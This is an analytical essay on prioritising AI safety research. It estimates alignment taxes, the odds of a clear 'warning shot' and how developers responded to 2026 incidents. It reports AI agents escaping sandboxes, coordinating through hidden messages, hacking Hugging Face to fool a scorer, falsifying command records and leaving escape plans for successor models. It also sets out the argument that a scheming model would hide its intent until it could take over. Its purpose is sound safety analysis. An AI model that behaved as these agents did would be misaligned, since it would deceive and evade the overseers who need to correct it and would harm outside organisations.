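*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has moved away from trying to explain them completely and now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

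*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy learns to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words. The second tries to rebuild the snapshot using only the description, and training rewards both copies when the result is close to the original. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't write this down.

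Neither source gives an overhead, so we can't properly apply the first half of the test. Judging by the design, the overhead is probably low for audits, where the tool would describe only a selection of snapshots. It is probably high for continuous monitoring, because having a full copy of a model describe every snapshot in every conversation would take many times more compute than the conversation itself. Developers could avoid this by using the tool only on cases that a probe has flagged.

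Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's use of the tool in audits didn't depend on that incident. The production monitors are harder to classify because their adoption followed a series of smaller incidents, which is neither the absence of a crisis nor one clear warning shot. Lindsey gives several reasons for the team's change of direction, one of which is that Claude and other AI systems had already misbehaved, including by attacking real people's computer systems.

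### How the tax changes with capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* explains why a method's classification as adoptable now or only after a crisis may change. If *C* is the total investment in making a dangerous technology more capable, and *S* is the total safety investment needed to keep it safe at that level, the required safety tax is *S* ÷ *C*. How this ratio changes over time depends on the kind of problem.

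Cotton-Barratt calls some problems *once-and-done*. After engineers discovered error-correcting codes, they could clean up noisy signals with negligible overhead, however much data they sent. Suppose safety needs 10 units of investment when capability has had 100, a tax of 10%. If that solves the problem permanently, the tax falls to 1% by the time capability investment reaches 1,000. Other problems are *ongoing*, like computer security, where each advance opens new ways to attack. For these, the tax stays at 10% if the safety requirement grows in proportion to capability investment, but reaches 100% at 1,000 units of capability investment if the requirement grows with its square.

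Most problems need both a big solution and permanent upkeep. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects the tax to peak and then settle at a lower long-run level, with the peak for AI coming when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones arrive, researchers (or their AI systems) should have worked out most of the theory. The peak would be higher if AI automated capabilities research before safety research.

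This curve describes what the whole problem requires, whereas the test measures the resources one method requires, and either can change without the other. The classifiers came to need fewer resources while the threat stayed much the same. Reading a model's written reasoning still takes fairly few resources, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method can remain easy enough to adopt without a crisis but stop being sufficient, and the estimate of its benefit should account for that possibility.

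Stepwise checking could also be adopted without a crisis. If the checking model accounts for all of the extra computing, and a probe could safely clear nine steps in ten, the extra computing would fall from 200% to about 20%, which a developer might conceivably accept. The guarantee would be weaker, because an AI system trying to hide a harmful step would only have to get it past the probe. The four-month delay would also remain. Even so, the three researchers have a version of the project that doesn't rely entirely on a crisis, and they should estimate its value separately before committing two years to the full version.

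### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods make models more capable, so developers have to adopt them to stay competitive. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The post cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that RLHF improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Every leading developer adopted RLHF, including some that the post describes as hardly caring about alignment.

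Some readers of the post disputed its accounting. RLHF rewards answers for being helpful and for being harmless, and one commenter doubted that dropping the harmlessness reward would make a model less capable. On that view, the safety component still has a positive tax, which is hidden by the gains from rewarding helpfulness. Another commenter pointed out that money spent on alignment carries a tax whenever it would have bought more capability elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also complicates the claim. It describes research in which RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and concludes that the known remedies still leave a slight loss.

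A more serious objection is that RLHF may not make models safer, whether its alignment tax is positive or negative. RLHF teaches models to avoid behaviour that human raters can recognise as bad, so measured misbehaviour will fall almost by definition, even in a model that has only learned to hide its faults. One critic of the post argued that RLHF therefore hides the failures that alignment researchers need to see, and that its profitability does further harm by encouraging companies to build more AI. If so, RLHF has a large alignment tax for society, even though it appears to have none for the company using it.

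The post's reply was that models without such training would readily explain to anyone how to make anthrax, and that nobody was claiming RLHF would work on much more powerful systems. Both points are fair, but neither answers the worry about hidden faults. For someone choosing research, the dispute affects estimates of a method's benefit and harm much more than estimates of its chance of being used. A method that raises profits will spread, but its spread is not evidence about whether it lowers the probability of catastrophe.

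### What the three researchers would give up

Researchers who work on stepwise checking give up the value of the best project they could do instead. If they could work on many inexpensive methods, the best project is work on the most valuable one, which may be worth several times the average.

The argument for a high opportunity cost rests on how readily developers adopt methods that burden them little. An alignment roadmap connected with AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, considers a situation where a leading company has solved alignment and its rivals have not. If the solution adds little burden, the company can share it and the rivals will use it, since they don't want a rogue AI either. If the burden is high, rivals who are racing hard will reject it, and their systems will probably go rogue.

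Lowering a method's alignment tax protects people from developers whom the researchers have never met and could not persuade. A high-tax method protects people from those developers only if governments compel them to use it, they all agree to use it, or someone stops them by force. However, a rival that adopts a method with no tax still has to implement it correctly, and the roadmap suggests that competitors might fail to do so.

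The main counterargument is that developers would build cheap methods anyway. All the researchers behind Constitutional Classifiers++ work at Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to cut its computing bill and annoy fewer customers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows Google working on the same kind of probe for its own models, and OpenAI's detectors also read internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to directly useful safety problems by December 2025, a year before Anthropic's team published its own change of priorities. So three outside researchers who had spent 2025 making misuse classifiers cheaper would have added very little.

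Several leading companies arrived at similar probes, which is the best available evidence that methods with a tax near 1% get adopted widely and that this happens without outside help. Wide adoption raises the chance of use, but adoption without outside help lowers the advance contribution. Anyone who counts only the first effect will overrate research on low-tax methods.

The reply is that companies have built the safety methods that protect their products and left gaps elsewhere. Blocking requests for weapons recipes prevents scandals and lawsuits this year, while training a model not to seek power brings in no revenue until systems are capable enough that omitting it does harm. *Alignment Pretraining* came from Geodesic Research, a small independent group, with co-authors from Oxford, Cambridge and the UK AI Security Institute. They noticed the same imbalance in open training data. The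 safety examples they used for later training, which came from the open model Olmo 3, dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, and hardly with deception or the pursuit of power. They also released their models, documents and tests for anyone to use, including companies that would never see a rival's internal work. A university group measured how badly simple safety training could damage reasoning models.

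Timing matters as well, even where a developer would get there eventually. Suppose *q* is the chance that the researchers succeed, *n* the chance that nobody else would build the method during the dangerous period, *d* the time by which they would otherwise beat others to it, and *T* the length of that period. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, then:

**advance contribution = q × (n + (1 − n) × d ÷ T)**

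These estimates assume a dangerous period of five years and a 50% chance of success. For a cheaper misuse classifier, a 2% chance that nobody else would build it and a lead of three months seem reasonable, which gives an advance contribution of about 0.03. For the training-data method, a 20% chance that nobody else would develop it and a lead of one year seem reasonable, which gives 0.18. These inputs are judgements, but people can debate them one at a time, and a few conversations with staff at the leading companies would improve them considerably.

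Each percentage point of benefit from the classifier, with a 0.9 chance of use, reduces expected risk by about 0.03 points. For the training-data method, with a 0.7 chance of use, the reduction is about 0.13 points. For stepwise checking, it is 0.046 points, based on the earlier chance of use of 0.23 and advance contribution of 0.2. Stepwise checking would therefore be a better project than the classifier if its benefit were more than about 0.7 times as large, and better than the training-data method if its benefit were more than about 2.7 times as large.

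If the two cheap methods would do equal good, the best alternative use of the researchers' time is therefore worth 0.13, and the crowding in classifier research doesn't reduce that figure. It would fall quickly if the leading companies began writing such training documents themselves. If the training-data method had the classifier's figures for *n* and *d*, it would be worth about 0.024 points per point of benefit, roughly half as much as stepwise checking.

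## The chance of a clear warning shot in time

The value calculated so far for stepwise checking assumes a 50% chance of a clear warning shot, a number chosen only as an illustration. Replacing it with an estimate takes some care, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a warning shot has happened. Some would say that the Hugging Face incident was one.

### Turning a vague event into a question

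To estimate the chance of a clear warning shot, a forecaster needs to know who must notice it, what it must show, how severe it must be and how late it can come and still be in time.

The people who must notice a warning shot are those who could get every leading developer to adopt a costly method, in practice senior US government officials or the heads of several leading developers. Anyone can check whether they acknowledged it publicly within, for example, 90 days, though nobody can directly observe whether they noticed.

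A forecasting question about the chance of a warning shot shouldn't also require AI developers to respond to it. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, on a site where people bet mostly play money, resolves yes only if a "singular event" makes at least two of six listed AI organisations "sharply change direction" and work much harder on alignment. The market's probability was 16% in April 2025 and still only 18% that December. These figures combine the chance of a warning shot with the chance that developers respond. Anyone who used them as the chance of a warning shot alone, then multiplied by the chance of adoption, would count developers' reluctance twice.

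The warning shot must show an AI system doing harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and the cause must be what the system was trying to do. If a better *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment for testing) would have prevented the harm, officials will ask for better sandboxes, which developers can supply without changing how they build models.

The severity threshold is harder to set, because attention doesn't closely follow damage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks that came before capable AI agents. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached only its billing systems, but the company stopped its pipeline, drivers queued for fuel and the White House got involved. The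 threshold should therefore include disruption of daily life as well as deaths and financial losses.

The deadline for a warning shot depends more on AI's abilities than on the calendar. A commenter on Manifold suggested asking whether AI would cause a dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths before it could do all the main kinds of work in a hard science. The commenter also considered allowing two more years after that point, but thought a warning shot would then come at least a decade too late. A method's deadline is the date when AI systems become able to cause an irreversible catastrophe, minus the time needed to put the method into use. If governments and companies take six months to agree on stepwise checking, and developers then take a year to build the full version, the warning shot must come at least 18 months before AI systems gain that ability.

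For stepwise checking, the question could then read:

> Before the deadline, will an AI system from a leading developer kill someone, cost outsiders $100 million or disrupt a public service for a day, without a human attacker directing it? And will senior US officials, or the heads of at least two leading developers, say publicly within 90 days that the harm was caused by what the system was trying to do, and not only by a failure to contain it?

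The thresholds are judgements, and a forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The Hugging Face incident was a clear warning shot in the basic sense, because officials noticed it and knew that the models had acted on their own. This question requires an even clearer one, and the incident wasn't severe enough to qualify and probably didn't have the right kind of cause.

### Why a dangerous system might give no warning

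A misaligned AI system that understood its situation could give no clear warning before trying to seize power. If it learns to deceive people and to judge whether an attempt would work before it is able to seize power, it will wait until it expects to win, so its first serious attempt will probably succeed. This can happen without a sudden jump in ability, just as a ship's captain may see no sign of a mutiny until enough sailors have joined for it to succeed, even if discontent has grown steadily for months. It is more likely if developers run many copies of one system, because copies with the same aims can wait together without fearing that a rival will move first.

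Carlsmith is less absolute, and expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them. But he expects fewer such incidents as systems get better at predicting what people will detect, whether or not alignment has improved. Attempts at correction can make this worse, because a developer who penalises a model for lying can punish only the lies that someone detects, and may therefore teach the model to lie more carefully. Incidents would then become rare, and the developer might take that as proof of success. Carlsmith also thinks the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, since seeing why power is useful and seeing how to avoid getting caught may take similar abilities.

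### Why warnings might come anyway

AI abilities are uneven. A system can be very good at finding software flaws yet misjudge whether anyone is watching, so it may start something it can't finish. Developers also replace their models frequently. A model that expects its successor to have different aims has a reason to act now, even with poor odds, because it may never get another chance. If progress is gradual, many models of middling ability will exist before one that could win outright. The essayist Gwern describes a similar argument that unintelligent models will make many failed attempts before any model is capable enough to be a real danger.

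Most warning shots wouldn't be failed attempts to seize power, however. People lie and embezzle without planning a coup, and an AI system with a modest aim, such as passing a test, gains nothing by waiting for years. The mutiny argument applies to systems with large, long-term aims. Someone can accept that a patient schemer would give no warning and still expect clumsier systems to reveal the problem first. The two sides disagree partly about which kind of system developers will build, and in what order.

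### The record from November 2025 to August 2026

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, reviews a run of incidents and argues that officials ignored nearly all of them.

| Incident | Date | What it showed | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a Chinese state hacking group, uses Claude Code | Reported November 2025 | AI could do 80–90% of the work in several successful cyber operations | One congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing |
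| Breaches of nine Mexican government agencies | December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker using Claude and ChatGPT could automate about 75% of an attack and steal hundreds of millions of records | Little or none |
| Claude Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox | Disclosed April 2026 | A model could break out of confinement, reach the internet and post on public web pages unprompted | Little or none |
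| JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker | Reported 1 July 2026 | AI could run an attack from start to finish, the first documented case | Little or none |
| Hugging Face incident | July 2026 | Models under test could escape and break into another company in order to cheat | Letters to OpenAI from leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general |

The essay is mainly about Washington, so the last column may omit what Mexican officials did. But its general point is hard to dispute. The Mexican breaches did by far the most harm of the five, and they drew far less attention than a break-in at an AI company.

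These incidents disprove the strongest version of the no-warning argument, in which the first visible misbehaviour is also the catastrophe. Two of the five involved models acting on their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported earlier cases in which their systems tried to cheat on tests or evade controls.

But we can't tell from the record what more strategic systems will do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the model in the Hugging Face incident was "hyperfocused" on solving its test, and a system in that state is not waiting for a better opportunity. On Carlsmith's account, we would also expect a run of early incidents before the decline.

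The argument from frequent replacement is weaker if a model can pass a plan on to its successor, because the model then has less reason to act before it is replaced. The attorneys general cited reports that an OpenAI agent had earlier left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's infrastructure.

Nine days after the Hugging Face disclosure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' live systems. That is about one run in 47,000, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's incident had prompted it to look. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice its agent's hacking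 until after someone had notified the FBI. AI systems evidently do such things more often than the public hears about them. For the next few years, the chance of a clear warning shot may therefore depend as much on who is looking, and who has to disclose what they find, as on how models behave.

### Why one incident broke through

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the Hugging Face incident made a good story and, above all, that the AI companies themselves stressed its importance. Only specialist security outlets covered JadePuffer. Anthropic described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican breaches came from lesser-known security firms.

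The timing in July fits this explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI followed five days later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The officials sent their letters after both disclosures. However, OpenAI's announcement also tied the break-in to its own most advanced models, so the timing can't show whether the officials were responding to who made the announcement or to what it said.

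GTG-1002 is a stronger test and counts against the explanation. Anthropic published a dedicated report on that campaign and newspapers put it on their front pages, yet the urgency was gone within a month. Officials may need an authoritative announcement to notice an incident, but an announcement isn't enough to hold their attention.

Who officials could blame may explain more. After GTG-1002 they could blame China, and after the Mexican breaches and JadePuffer they could blame criminals. The Mythos escape had no attacker but no obvious victim either. The Hugging Face incident had no human attacker, but it had a victim that had reported it to the police (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026) and involved an American company whose chief executive Congress could summon.

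Novelty may also have contributed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that OpenAI's model created an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and that Anthropic's three incidents appear to have been less serious, which may be why the letters went to OpenAI. The five incidents differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered most. Still, another sandbox escape that harms nobody outside the company would probably draw little reaction.

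The officials who did react were worried mainly about containment. The House members questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured its testing environments, and the attorneys general accused the company of acting without "reasonable controls or oversight". Axios called the incident a *cybersecurity* warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the system was "definitely rogue" in the sense that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own. Few people would conclude from the incident that developers must check every step of a model's reasoning, so the value of stepwise checking still depends largely on a clearer warning shot.

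### Published forecasts

No published question matches the one above, but several cover parts of it. In mid-2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked eight superforecasters, and four to six experts per question who were worried about AI, how likely several warning shots were (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). The closest match is a "deceptive AI warning shot" by 2030, in which, after a costly incident, developers or other experts "conclude that a top lab's AI system behaved deceptively". The superforecasters gave this a 32% chance on average, and the experts 66%.

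The participants also estimated the chance that developers would shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it "displays a power-seeking behavior", such as hoarding resources or spreading copies of itself. The averages were 38% and 54%. On a similar Manifold question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, a few traders put the chance at 66%. The participants gave average chances of 16% and 37% that AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030.

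With so few participants, a single person can change these averages a lot. The survey is more useful for showing whose minds a warning shot would change. On average, a deceptive-AI incident would roughly triple the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, but multiply the experts' by only 1.1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found something similar in a different group, where theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would.

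Other questions specify the severity of an event but don't define its cause narrowly enough. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* specifies "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B 2021 USD in economic damage", and 136 forecasters put the chance at 80%. Metaculus' estimate is 40% when the thresholds are 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Damage from a faulty trading program could meet either question's criteria without being evidence about a model's aims, so the chance of a clear warning shot of the same severity is lower than these figures.

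The deadline matters a lot in Manifold's market on whether AI will cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives. Traders put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030. If no such incident occurs by the end of 2026, those prices imply a 27% chance of one in 2027, or (45 − 25) ÷ 75, and a 61% chance of one in the four years to the end of 2030.

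Forecasters have already predicted one incident later than it happened. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) covers systems outside the AI's "designated environment", and its estimate in November 2025 was 20 November 2028. In an earlier set of forecasts on Metaculus, the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2027 to May 2030. On a plain reading of the question, the Hugging Face incident counts, and it happened about six months before the early end of that range. Forecasters did expect such an event eventually. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, which covers the years through 2032, stood at 88%. Forecasts from sixteen people on one Metaculus question are thin evidence, but they are a reason to expect incidents somewhat sooner than older forecasts suggest.

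### Estimating the chance of a clearer shot

If the Hugging Face incident is enough to get stepwise checking adopted, the first factor in the formula is already 1. If it isn't, the researchers need to estimate the chance that a clearer warning shot comes in time. They can't reuse an old forecast for "a warning shot" without adjusting it, because part of that probability covered an event that has now happened.

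None of the five incidents meets the stricter question's criteria, but that doesn't imply a yearly rate of zero. A common statistical convention for this situation, based on the Jeffreys prior, is to divide half an event by the length of time observed. This gives 0.6 a year for the roughly ten months from November 2025 to August 2026, or about 0.13 a year counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The shorter period begins with an alarming incident and so probably exaggerates the rate, while the longer one includes years when models could hardly have caused such an event. A middle value of 0.3 a year seems reasonable. It implies a 26% chance of at least one clearer warning shot in the first year, close to the 27% that Manifold's prices imply for a billion-dollar incident in 2027.

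The rate could rise. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Epoch AI expects many more such incidents if these hacking abilities become widely available or AI systems take offensive action by themselves. Companies are also searching harder. Meta disclosed a hacking case on 6 August, within days of the letters to OpenAI.

The chance of a clear warning shot could also fall, and not only because developers improve their safeguards. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists suddenness and surprise among the conditions for a successful shot, and warns that people get used to a gradual series of incidents. The first escape from a sandbox was news, but the tenth may not be, so each incident makes it harder for the next one to serve as a warning. More strategic models might also be better at hiding their misbehavior, as Carlsmith expects.

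A clearer warning shot could also come from new facts about an old incident. On Metaculus, fourteen forecasters gave a 7% chance that, before 2027, the "swarm" of agents in the July 2026 incident will be confirmed to have stolen the weights of any OpenAI model, which are the files that make up the model. Confirmation would show that an AI system may be running outside its developer's control, and not only that a test was badly secured.

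### How the time left changes the answer

Let *r* be the yearly rate of clearer shots, *T* the number of years until AI systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and *L* the time needed to put the method into use. If the rate is constant and *T* is greater than *L*:

**P(clearer shot in time) = 1 − e^(−r × (T − L))**

The third column below shows the formula's results with *L* at 18 months. The fourth column assumes that the rate starts at 0.3 and falls by a quarter every year, as it might if systems learn to hide or people stop paying attention.

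| Years until the danger | Years in which a shot would be in time | Constant rate of 0.3 | Rate falling by a quarter each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 65% | 48% |
| 18 | 16.5 | 99% | 64% |

If dangerous systems arrive within two years, a clearer warning shot will probably come too late, whether or not incidents become rarer. If they arrive much later, the chance depends mainly on whether incidents become rarer. At a constant rate, a clearer shot is almost certain eventually, but with the falling rate the chance never exceeds 65%. For arrival times in between, the starting rate matters most. With five years left, constant rates of 0.13 and 0.6 give chances of 37% and 88%.

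Forecasts of *T* differ by centuries. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study from spring 2023, the median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among participants worried about AI and 2450 among sceptics. The 18-year row roughly corresponds to 2045. The table also includes two shorter periods because such forecasts may be too slow, as the one about unauthorised access was.

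A person unsure about *T* should calculate the chance for each possible date, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each date. Suppose the three researchers give a 40% probability to two years, 40% to five and 20% to eighteen. With the falling rate, the chance of a clearer shot in time is 0.4 × 13% + 0.4 × 48% + 0.2 × 64%, or about 37%. Averaging the dates first would give 6.4 years and a chance of 55%. That is too high because the extra years in the long forecast add little to the chance of a shot, while the short forecast leaves a chance of only 13%.

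A warning shot can also come in time for the world to respond but before the researchers finish their prototype, which takes two years. This lowers the contribution of their advance work but doesn't change the 37% chance of a clear shot in time. If the chance of adoption after a shot stays at 42%, as in the earlier example, replacing the assumed 50% with 37% lowers the chance that a shot brings stepwise checking into use from 21% to about 16%.

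## What developers and governments did after the Hugging Face incident

The 42% chance that a clear warning shot leads to adoption came from an invented example. The best real evidence is the response to the Hugging Face incident, which is a single case but was a clear warning shot. By early December 2026, developers and officials had had more than four months to respond.

### What happened in July 2026

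OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out long tasks, inside sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that in May, during training, agents had begun leaving one another messages in a shared internal service and using it to reach the internet. In July, agents did both again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

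The test's design contributed to the incident. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the models' behaviour. Two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on it and published a 91-page report on 26 August. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators corrected the early story that the agents were looking for an answer key. The agents could already work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool it. Some falsified records of the commands they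 had run. Between three and six agents briefly considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did. The investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because it showed that capable agents with weak safeguards can evade restrictions, coordinate without permission and do dangerous things nobody told them to do. OpenAI blamed both weak safeguards and misalignment. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and agents had adopted goals from one another. The incident's cause therefore came closer to meeting the stricter forecasting question's criteria than the officials' letters suggested, but the damage was still too small to meet them.

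OpenAI had also failed to act on earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in May, and that on 27 June on-call staff traced an alert to the same behaviour but decided not to stop the test. OpenAI repaired the service after it failed in early July, then resumed testing. It changed its research practices only after the agents had harmed another company.

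### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its main measures on 18 August, citing both the incident and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The incident clearly caused the first emergency steps, because OpenAI stopped many tool-using research runs immediately after it. The Astra finding caused at least one later rule, which requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. For most of the other measures, outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

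| Kind of measure | Measure | Announced in 2026 | Stated cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method extended | Required chain-of-thought monitoring | 18 August | About 20% of the computing being monitored | Monitoring still part of OpenAI's approach in November |
| Existing method extended | Alignment training at more stages | 18 August | No figure | Alignment work still part of its approach in November |
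| New engineering | More isolated training and test environments | 18 August | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | An agent got out on 20 September; OpenAI then moved to offline environments |
| New engineering | Alerts that can stop a run | 18 August | No separate figure | Automatic shutdown failed on 20 September |
| Costly restraint | Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 18 August | Two weeks | Over by the time of the announcement |
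| Costly restraint | Largest planned run on hold | 18 August | A delay of unstated length | Restart not confirmed |
| Costly restraint | Pause in all tool use by the most capable models | Late September | At most 11 days | Ended on 1 October |

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring (automated reading of a model's written reasoning) on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the incident. The new monitoring requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is absorbing the cost instead of charging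 for it, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how good the monitors are, because during the investigation OpenAI improved their ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident.

The changes to alignment training also mostly extended existing work. OpenAI is making wider use of automated graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. It is also building new exercises that train models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. According to its technical report, many of the methods "were in development well before the incident".

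Some safeguards that OpenAI already had would have made a large difference. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI had left these protections out to measure the models' full abilities. A company can therefore use a method every day and still not apply it where the danger arises.

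Fortune (2026) reported that the largest runs were on hold but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause but argued that a developer should get enough time to meet a safety standard instead of a fixed delay.

### The second escape and the restart

A real incident soon tested the new safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

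OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its "safety case", a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the network restrictions and the shutdown failed.

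OpenAI said this pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Teams of its own agents then tried to break out of their environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported three weeks later that training had resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the restart covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models.

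The fate of the largest run is less clear. In August, OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. The news of the restart concerned stronger containment, which is a different condition, and BNN Bloomberg's account doesn't mention the largest run. If it restarted with the others, the hold lasted about ten weeks at most, counting from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The delay to Astra was also temporary. By November, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, was comparing GPT-6 Astra with a newer OpenAI model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

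The monitoring and isolation have lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still lists both among its safeguards. It is less clear how well they work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

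OpenAI may also make the changes harder to reverse. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models should not continue without structured safety documentation. It was still working on a framework to add this requirement to its rules. Companies can also weaken such rules, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause.

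### What other developers did

Other developers mostly searched their records and disclosed what they found. Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs in direct response to OpenAI's incident. Meta's disclosure followed within weeks, though the timing alone doesn't show what prompted it. Problems also emerged at companies that test OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that on 29 July one of them, Irregular, reported that a configuration error had given models internet access during an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

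These searches made later incidents more likely to come to light, but no rival is known to have paused training in response. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, said the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Perez added that no lab had a robust solution, and hoped a coordinated slowdown would give everyone time to find one.

By the end of August, nearly 1,400 people had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and Meta AI's chief scientist. The statement shows that some of the people best placed to order a pause were asking for government help to coordinate one. It dates from the same month as the incident, so it isn't good evidence of what the incident changed.

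A developer that hasn't had an incident faces the same competition as before, and an incident at a rival may even give it a chance to catch up. This matters a lot for stepwise checking, because OpenAI's rivals would have to adopt it too. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable hacking abilities soon.

### How governments responded

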